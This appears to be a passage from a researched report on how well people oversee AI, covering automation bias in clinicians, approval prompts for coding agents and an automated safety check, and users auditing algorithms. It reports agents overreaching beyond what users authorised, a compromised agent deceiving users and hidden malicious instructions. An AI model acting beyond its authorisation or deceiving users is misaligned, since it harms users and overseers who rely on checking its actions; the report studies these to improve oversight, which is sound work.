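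Later results are less favourable. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, requiring a written response to the warning produced no clear benefit. People followed the chatbot 63.0% of the time, compared with 53.7% when they could dismiss the warning. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found that forcing makes automation bias worse.

*AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) shows one way that deciding before seeing the AI's answer can fail. In one of its experiments, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, a task most people do well. The AI system was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, people saw its answer immediately. In another, they decided first, saw its answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their minds.

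People were 93.2% accurate when they decided before seeing the AI's answer and about 92.3% accurate when they saw it immediately, a difference that could be due to chance. When wrong advice contradicted a decision they had already made, they usually rejected it. But in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, they had already made the same mistake, so its answer gave them no reason to reconsider. As a result, when people decided first, they ended up agreeing with about 38% of the AI's errors, compared with 28% when they saw its answer from the start.

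The practice manager could use this method on a sample by deciding how urgent 20 messages are before she sees how the agent handled them. She could not do this for every message, because she would be repeating the agent's work. The comparison would reveal only errors that she and the agent do not share. If both read "a bit swollen" as routine, the booking would pass the check.

### When people and AI do better together

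*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combinations showed losses on tasks that required a decision and gains on tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Nearly all of this work predates current agents.

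When people outperformed the AI system, the two together usually did better than either alone, but when the AI system outperformed people, the combination usually did worse than the AI system alone. The same manager could therefore improve the agent's choice of dentist, where her judgment is better, but make its answers about drug interactions worse by overruling them.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains this mathematically. A person and an AI system often rely on the same information, and people tend to count it twice. If the manager and the agent both class a message as routine because the patient asked for a "check-up", their agreement is little more evidence than either judgment alone. In this model, a person who correctly allows for the overlap always adds some value, but a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with a person who doesn't.

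People may also work poorly with AI because they never learn which of their decisions were wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 74 studies from the meta-analysis and found better joint results where participants received feedback on their decisions' outcomes. Studies that provided explanations tended to have good joint results if they also gave feedback, and poor ones if they did not. These comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, but they fit the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people repaired more silent defects after feedback.

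The practice manager gets very little feedback of this kind. She hears about a double booking within a day, because two patients arrive at once. If she approves a check-up for someone who needed urgent care, the patient may go to a hospital instead, and the manager may never find out that the booking was wrong.

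## Does medical expertise protect clinicians from wrong AI advice?

A practice manager who can't judge the agent's advice about painkillers would probably show it to a dentist. Clinicians are the most thoroughly studied group of experts who usually don't know machine learning. Experience often makes them better at rejecting wrong AI advice, but how much it helps varies widely between experiments.

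Most of these experiments test whether a clinician can judge a single case, but auditing an AI system means judging how it performs over many cases. Doctors have done poorly in the closest test of that ability.

### Experience and wrong suggestions

Doctors accepted wrong machine readings long before language models existed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in about a quarter of cases, and about 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

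*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes the best-known experiment with AI advice, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each image, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

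A more recent simulation by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 trainee radiologists. They read written reports of 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and chose the next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening. Half the estimates were deliberately wrong. The advanced trainees among them had all completed a placement in breast radiology.

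| Who decided, and from what | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, images | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, images | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists, images | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage trainees, written reports | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced trainees, written reports | 90.7% | 89.3% |

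Experience helped in both experiments, but wrong advice hardly affected the advanced trainees, while even very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images that came with wrong advice. The materials may explain the difference. The written reports already described what was in the breast, so an advanced trainee only had to know what to do about it, whereas the radiologists had to find the evidence in the image. The false estimates in the reports also differed from the correct versions by 33 to 80 percentage points. Expertise may therefore protect people best when the evidence is plain and the error is large.

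The early-stage trainees' results were worst in cases of cancer, where mistakes were most dangerous. They chose the right action 92% of the time when the AI estimate was correct and 48% when it was wrong. They trusted wrong estimates only slightly less, with a typical confidence of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for correct ones. The advanced trainees' typical confidence was 5 for correct estimates and 1 for wrong ones.

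Trainees who recognised a problem did not always take the right action either. When they classified a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still followed the estimate when choosing what to do 19.4% of the time. Similarly, a dentist might recognise an infection in a patient's message and still leave the agent's routine booking in place.

These figures don't show how often such mistakes happen in hospitals, because the AI advice was wrong far more often than advice from a product in clinical use would be, no patient was at risk, and there were only ten trainees at each level. The table also compares results after right and wrong advice, so each gap combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice.

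In another experiment in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They apparently searched less effectively when the AI marked nothing. With only ten readers, the size of the drop is uncertain.

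Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

### Explanations and the order of events

Wrong predictions also mislead clinicians who diagnose from written cases. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* (Nahm, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised study in which a biased AI model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which correct AI advice greatly helped 223 health professionals, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without any advice. It also reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation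 bias and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

The effect of an AI's explanation may depend on the reader's expertise. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions with an AI system and several kinds of explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of the published results, reports that explanations written by a language model had the largest effect on lay people. They raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong.

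If both figures are percentage points, such explanations help lay readers overall only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 ÷ 34). A good system would easily exceed that, but the explanations would still make its remaining errors, which are what an auditor is looking for, harder for lay readers to catch.

The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even when it gave a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that experts compare an explanation with what they already know, while less experienced readers may treat it as part of the evidence. If so, the practice has a good reason to send clinical replies to a dentist, since the manager might believe a paragraph about painkillers just because it is fluent.

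The physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own view, particularly when it came with a written explanation. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, however, people who decided first had sometimes already made the same mistake as the AI. Deciding first probably helps most when the person is likely to be right unaided, as an experienced doctor often is with a familiar condition.

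### Twenty hours of AI training

Training in how AI systems fail might also help clinicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using the usual reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the model's own recommendations, and the other half received versions with errors the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

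| | Original recommendations | Errors planted in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the two groups' reasoning scores differed by 14 points. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. Wrong recommendations could not have misled physicians who never looked at them, so the effect on those who did look was probably larger still.

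The trial shows that this course did not make physicians immune to wrong AI advice. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

A shorter lesson also had limited success with beginners. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students attended a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI and then worked through a diagnosis with a chatbot. They did not reliably distinguish its helpful influence from the harmful.

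### Doctors who did not seem to copy

A trial with real patients provides stronger evidence on the other side. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that interviewed patients at two hospitals in western China before they saw a specialist. The chatbot wrote a report with the patient's history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Two-thirds of the patients used the chatbot, and the rest went straight to the specialist.

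Tao and colleagues checked whether specialists were adopting the chatbot's text by comparing their notes on patients who had used it with their notes on other patients. Adopted text should have made the two sets differ, but an automatic classifier could hardly tell them apart, and the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment showed no clear differences. The researchers took this as compelling evidence that doctors had not directly adopted the chatbot's output.

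The trial provides good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's reports wholesale, but much weaker evidence that they would have caught a serious error. The reports and the doctors' notes disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the type of information, and more than a fifth of the notes were blank. When the notes were not blank, they agreed with the reports at least 92% of the time. If a chatbot and a doctor usually reach the same conclusion anyway, the notes will look much the same whether or not the doctor relied on the chatbot. Nobody planted errors in the reports, so the trial did not measure what share of errors the doctors would catch.

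The specialists also had little time to check. They spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, and the consultation that followed lasted about three minutes, compared with nearly four and a half for patients who had not used the chatbot. Of the 111 specialists, 63 said the tool was useful for their decisions and named its diagnostic suggestions among the most valuable features, so some were probably taking its advice into account, even if they wrote their own notes.

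Still, the doctors had an advantage that people in most experiments lack. They met the patient right after reading the report, so they could ask questions and get answers that didn't come from the chatbot. A dentist who reviews the agent's draft reply has only the patient's message to check it against, unless she calls the patient.

Checking notes that software has drafted from a recorded consultation is a different task, because the clinician was present and can compare the draft with her own memory. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) reports that reviews of such tools found omissions, misattributed statements and subtle inventions, and that no system was consistently free of errors. The reviews examined drafts before clinicians had corrected them, so they do not show how many errors end up in patients' records. Omissions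 are likely to be the hardest errors for a clinician to notice, as they were for Virk and Liu's marketing professionals. Van Zyl also worries that a clinician's memory of the case may fade if she only makes light edits to the draft.

### When the system is better than the doctor

Having a person check an AI system is harder to justify when the system makes fewer mistakes than the person. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six complex written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

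The physicians gained little from access to an AI tool that was better at diagnosis than they were. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject found a tendency to override algorithms known to be more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The confidence that helps doctors reject wrong AI advice could therefore also make them reject correct advice.

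A doctor who spots a wrong diagnosis also has to find the right one, which makes it harder to improve on a system that diagnoses better than she does. Suppose the system diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly, and the doctor reviewing its work would get 50 right on her own. If she notices half of the system's 20 errors and finds the right diagnosis for half of those, she corrects five. She would probably correct fewer, because the system is better at diagnosis and still got these cases wrong. If she also overrules more than five of the system's 80 correct diagnoses, she makes the overall result worse.

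A clinician would lose less by ordering another test when in doubt, and she may know things about the patient that the AI system never received.

Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone.

Adding AI to human work can improve results, and the best evidence comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that compared AI-supported readings with the usual practice, in which two radiologists read each scan. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The number of cancers found between screening rounds did not increase.

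Sánchez suggests that doctors benefit more from AI in screening because they can check a marked spot on an image quickly. Checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the evidence that people rely on AI less blindly when checking is easy.

The skill needed to check AI advice may also weaken as clinicians use AI. Sánchez reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In procedures done without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study only compared two periods, so the drop might reflect changes in the patients or the season. If the doctors did lose skill, a practice could not count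 on its dentist to stay as good at catching the agent's errors as she was when the practice bought the agent.

All of this makes the system's accuracy with a clinic's own patients more important. If the agent is right more often than the dentist, she should defer to it on most cases, but she can't establish that it is more accurate from its results on somebody else's test.

### Sixty patients and a meaningless label

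In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians could learn from the outcomes of a series of patients that an AI system was wrong. This is much closer to auditing than any of the trials above, because the physicians did not have to reach a diagnosis and the evidence against the system built up gradually.

In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect.

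| | Effective drug, "high" label | Effective drug, "low" label | Useless drug, "high" label | Useless drug, "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Average rating of the drug out of 100 | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

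Most physicians trusted the labels. In the first experiment, they rated the AI system's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average. In the second, they also failed to notice that the drug was useless.

The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the fault. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to more of the patients labeled "high", so more of those patients recovered. The treatment rates imply that about 65% of the "high" group recovered, compared with 48% of the "low" group. A physician who simply compared the groups would have mistaken the effect of her own treatment decisions for evidence that the labels were accurate.

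To expose the fault, a physician needed to compare treated and untreated patients within each group. But physicians left only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated, too few to show what would have happened without the drug. They left about 13 of the "low" patients untreated, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly right. In the second experiment, physicians had more untreated patients in both groups but were still badly wrong about both, so a lack of comparisons does not fully explain their errors.

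The same thing could happen at the dental practice. If the manager phones only the patients whose messages the agent marked urgent, she will keep finding people in pain and may conclude that the agent sorts messages well. To find out whether it misses emergencies, she would have to phone some patients it marked as routine.

Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in ordinary internet users, so medical training offered no obvious protection, although they did not test the two groups side by side. Because the disease was invented, physicians could not use what they knew about real ones. Nobody told the physicians whether the AI system had been validated, and Vinas and colleagues think the physicians might have weighed the evidence more seriously if they had known the system was experimental.

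### Faults that no single patient reveals

Clinicians outside the laboratory also see one patient at a time, so a poor system can stay in use for a long time. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false.

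The published rates imply that, in 100 hospital stays, about 7 patients had sepsis. The model flagged about 2 of them, along with about 16 patients who did not have it. A doctor on the ward could notice that most alerts were false. But the model gave no alert for the other 5 patients with sepsis, so even if she recognised their sepsis herself, she might never realise that the model had missed it.

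A fault can also go undetected because each result looks reasonable on its own. Another system in Sánchez's review selected patients for extra care using their past medical costs as a measure of illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the system underestimated Black patients' needs. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have detected this. Researchers discovered it by comparing the scores of 49,618 patients with their actual health. In their simulation, using a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

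*Do as AI say*, an earlier study of physicians' responses to AI advice, suggests giving clinicians a library of selected test cases that show where a system is strong and where it is weak. A dentist could use it to learn which kinds of message deserve a closer look. But its designers would choose the cases, which may not represent the patients of a particular practice.

To count the sepsis model's misses, the researchers needed to know which patients had sepsis, including those the model never flagged, but they didn't need to understand how it worked. A dental practice could do the same kind of count by listing last year's emergency patients and looking up what the agent told each of them. The dentist would first need to use their expertise to decide which patients had really needed urgent care.

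## Does asking a person to approve each action catch the unsafe ones?

A dental practice can count last year's emergencies to see where its agent went wrong, but only after patients have had the wrong advice. An approval prompt is supposed to stop a harmful action before it happens, but in a large experiment by Anthropic, people refused only about one dangerous action in seven.

### How approval prompts work

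The program that runs the agent pauses before an action, describes it to the user and waits for an answer. At the dental practice, the manager might see a prompt to approve cancelling Mrs Byrne's 10:30 appointment. If the manager refuses, the appointment stays in the calendar and the agent has to try something else or stop.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* compares approval prompts with the alternatives in Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. A sandbox, a sealed-off area where the agent can do little damage, is safe, but someone has to configure it for each new ability. Switching the prompts off takes no effort and gives no protection. Prompts are a compromise that needs no setup and leaves the decision to the user.

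In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Four of them relied on frequent permission prompts at least some of the time. The fifth, a ChatGPT mode that controlled a remote browser, did not let users approve or refuse anything. Settings could also mislead users, as when the Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though the permission was set to "Needs approval".

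Many approval prompts tell the user very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action.

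### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

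Anthropic ran the same commands through its automated check, an AI model that decides whether an action is safe and whether the user has authorised it. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

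People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic attributes such declines to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention the more prompts they see. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were hastier from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

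### What does the person add?

The check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people refused 6 of those 116. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. A person would have to answer a prompt for every action the check allows, which is nearly every action, to gain that 0.6 of a percentage point.

The person adds so little partly because people and the check tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have refused about 16 of the 116 (13.6%). They refused only 6, and chance would rarely produce a shortfall that large.

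A person who can overrule the check could even make things worse. When the check blocks an action, Claude Code sometimes asks the user for permission to proceed. If users answered as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the check had caught. They might well be more careful if they knew the check had blocked the command, but the experiment did not test this.

### The missing false alarm rate

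Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check stopped a safe command in this experiment, so the hit rates of 13.6% and 89% can't show how well either told dangerous commands from safe ones.

Other data give a rough idea of how often people and the check block safe actions. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, so they can't be refusing many safe ones. An earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, but it also missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

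Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. People who refuse 13.6% of dangerous actions and 3% of safe ones would stop about 1 dangerous action and 300 safe ones. A check that refuses 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones would stop about 9 dangerous actions and 40 safe ones. These rates come from different people and different tasks, but the check would have to perform far worse than its published results to do worse than the people.

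The 97% approval rate is by itself weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only 1 in 1,000 were dangerous. Better evidence that people have stopped reading the requests is that they approve the planted commands and that many try to avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts switched off.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the experiment to justify replacing prompts with the check by default. The testers were not working on their own systems and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do harm. Responding in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that prompt fatigue is real but points out that the check let through 11% of dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's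 separate claim that the check resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

Anthropic had an AI model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which to use, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

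### Everyday tasks and clearer prompts

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people much more like a practice manager. They worked outside the software industry and supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

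The 34 people who approved every action individually blocked about 60% of this overreach and allowed 94% of the actions that the task required. Their choices varied greatly with the action. Only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, while 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might welcome the call.

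A better approval prompt can also help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines actions that look harmless until the user knows what came before. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file. A conventional prompt gives the user no reason to object. The paper's version includes the user's restriction and the fact that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

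Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. With the conventional prompt, people refused 45% of the unsafe actions and 8% of the legitimate ones. With the new prompt, they refused 76% and 14%. Refusals of unsafe actions rose much more than refusals of legitimate ones, so people were better at telling the two apart as well as more cautious. The typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. A plain log with the same information raised refusals of unsafe actions to 68%, so most of the improvement came from the extra information. The remaining gain could be due to chance.

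An online game provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports more than 40,000 plays in which people approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, but players also blocked many safe commands, including one that 59% of them refused. The players had chosen a game about spotting threats, so they were probably more alert than people at work.

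| Who decided | Share of requests that were unsafe | Unsafe requests refused | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, coding (Anthropic) | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Volunteers, conventional prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| People outside software, everyday tasks (Yan) | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Game players (scalex.dev) | About 34% | About 67% | No overall rate |

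People did by far the worst where unsafe requests were rarest and nobody had told them to look for any. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the reason, but Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. If they are right, the three higher figures overstate how well people would do with a real agent.

### Would fewer, larger decisions work better?

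Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a whole task before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

That may be true, but a plan also contains more to object to. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any single action, and the objections are independent. The chance of objecting to at least one of 16 actions is then 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Users would therefore reject plans covering 16 actions at the same rate even if they read them no more closely. A user may also reject a plan just because they want something different, which has nothing to do with safety. People who ask for a plan probably intend to read it, while individual prompts interrupt them in the middle of something else.

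Experiments offer only limited support for asking people to approve larger decisions. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents either at a few chosen points or only at the end. Checking along the way cut task time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it, but the study did not measure whether people stopped unsafe actions. In a study by He and colleagues, involving people in an agent's planning and execution did not make their trust match the agent's performance, possibly because plausible but wrong plans misled them.

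Yan tested even broader decisions by having one group of 35 people set standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group answered about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for those who approved each action.

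Participants mostly postponed the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Fifty-six prompts were about something the participant had earlier said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. They still reported feeling highly in control. A "never" rule would have worked better for private information, because the task required none of the actions it would have blocked, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

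### Would a shop owner or clinic manager do better?

A practice manager has some advantages over the paid testers. The approval prompts she sees can describe actions in ordinary words, and she knows her dentists and many of her patients. If the agent asks to book a root canal into a 15-minute slot, she can spot the mistake without technical knowledge. She also has to deal with the patient if she approves a mistake.

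But the testers had been hired to work with the agent, while she may be answering the phone or taking a payment when the prompt appears. She will usually be right to approve, which gives her little reason to keep reading carefully. Knowing her field may not protect her either. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 people noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them, and that technical experts were often more susceptible.

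She would probably do better than the testers when the prompt shows the harm. She would have no such advantage with "Cancel Mrs Byrne's appointment?" if the request came from a different Mrs Byrne, because the prompt would look the same. Showing the patient's message and date of birth beside the question would give her a chance to notice the error.

The manager may also see fewer prompts in future. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that the automated check would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its paid plans, although its published comparison with human reviewers covers only coding. Where a product still lets the practice choose, the number of prompts matters. An agent that asks before each of 50 daily bookings would show her 50 prompts on the first day. One that asks only before cancelling an appointment, twice a day, would take five working weeks to show her as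 many.

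## What do ordinary users and professionals find that AI specialists miss?

People have a better record of finding faults when they start from something that struck them as wrong while using a system than when they answer approval prompts. Ordinary users and clinicians have found real faults that specialists' testing missed, usually because they knew something about the setting that the specialists did not. It is much less clear how many of their reports were mistaken.

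### Knowing where to look

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) gave the name "everyday algorithm audit" to something users were already doing: noticing harmful behaviour in a system during normal use, then trying to understand it and sometimes testing it. The paper describes a product team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software, but learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

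Anyone who attends a mosque would notice that mistake at once. If none of the test pictures showed a mosque, the team could have doubled its testing for gender and racial bias and still missed it. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that specialists' audits are "limited to the hypotheses that experts think to test".

Staff at a dental practice have plenty of this kind of knowledge. Some older patients call a denture a "plate", so a message might read, "My plate has snapped and I've a wedding on Saturday." An engineer testing the booking agent would probably never write that, but the practice manager may hear something like it every month and knows that the patient needs a denture repair before the weekend.

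Shen and colleagues found 15 everyday audits by starting with well-known cases and searching the news and social media for more. Unsuccessful audits rarely make the news, so these cases show that users can find serious faults, but not how often they do.

### Twitter's cropped photographs

Twitter used software to crop large pictures for previews, choosing the part where people were likely to look. In September 2020, a user posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague, whose face Zoom had failed to recognise. Twitter's preview showed only the user, who had lighter skin. When the user swapped the two sides of the picture and posted it again, the preview still left out the colleague.

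Another user made a long picture with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, since Obama's was blue. A user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell.

Swapping the ties tested whether the software was following the red tie. If it had been, the preview would have switched to Obama. Users needed no knowledge of neural networks to run this test, only a rival explanation and a way to change one thing at a time. They also varied the background and contrast, and tried cartoon characters and dogs.

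Twitter had said it tested the software for bias before using it. After the users' audit, the company promised to rely less on the software and to give people more control over their previews.

The users had good evidence that the software sometimes left out Black faces, but weaker evidence about how often. The software has to favour one face in any pair, so it would pick the white face about half the time even if skin colour made no difference. If someone chose ten pairs in advance, the preview would show the white face in all ten by chance only once in 1,024 attempts. But if thousands of people try pairs and mostly share the striking results, long runs of white faces will appear whether or not the software is biased. Shen and colleagues note that users had no good way to track one another's findings.

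The number of people who took up a complaint also affected whether anything changed. In January 2019, a Twitter user noticed that the same software cropped out the heads of two women in a news picture while keeping those of two men. Only a handful of people took up the complaint, there was hardly any testing, and it had little effect. Shen and colleagues consider several possible reasons for the difference, including the prominence of the Black Lives Matter movement in 2020, but leave the question open.

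### Yelp's missing comparison

Small business owners had a stronger motive to investigate the review site Yelp. Shen and colleagues cite research that found restaurants were 30–49% more likely to fill their seats after a half-star rise in their Yelp rating. Yelp uses software to decide which reviews look genuine, and only those count towards the rating.

From about 2011, business owners began to suspect that Yelp was punishing businesses that did not advertise. Many reported on Yelp's discussion forum that good reviews had disappeared from the main page after they turned down a Yelp salesperson who phoned to sell them advertising. Owners compared the hidden reviews with the visible ones, and some reviewers visited businesses and posted reviews to see whether they would appear. Others on the forum suggested instead that the software was more likely to hide reviews by people who had few friends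 on the site, had no profile picture or usually wrote very short reviews.

The owners' accounts could all have been honest and still have misled them. Suppose 20,000 owners decline an offer in one month, and the software hides a good review at 5% of businesses every month, whether or not they advertise. About 1,000 owners would lose a good review within a month of saying no. If one in ten of them complained, the forum would contain 100 true stories that fitted the theory.

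To test the theory, the owners needed to know how often reviews disappeared at businesses that had bought advertising or that Yelp had never phoned. The forum was a poor place to find out because it attracted people who had lost reviews. Shen and colleagues report that almost 700 lawsuits followed, that none succeeded, and that the case failed for lack of scientific evidence. The owners' failure to prove bias does not show that Yelp's software was fair.

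The Eticas Foundation, which works on auditing algorithms, objects that audits by end users place the burden on individuals who may not have the technical knowledge to build a case. The business owners on Yelp fit that description. They had noticed a pattern and cared a great deal about it, but they lacked a comparison group.

### Faults that one person can prove

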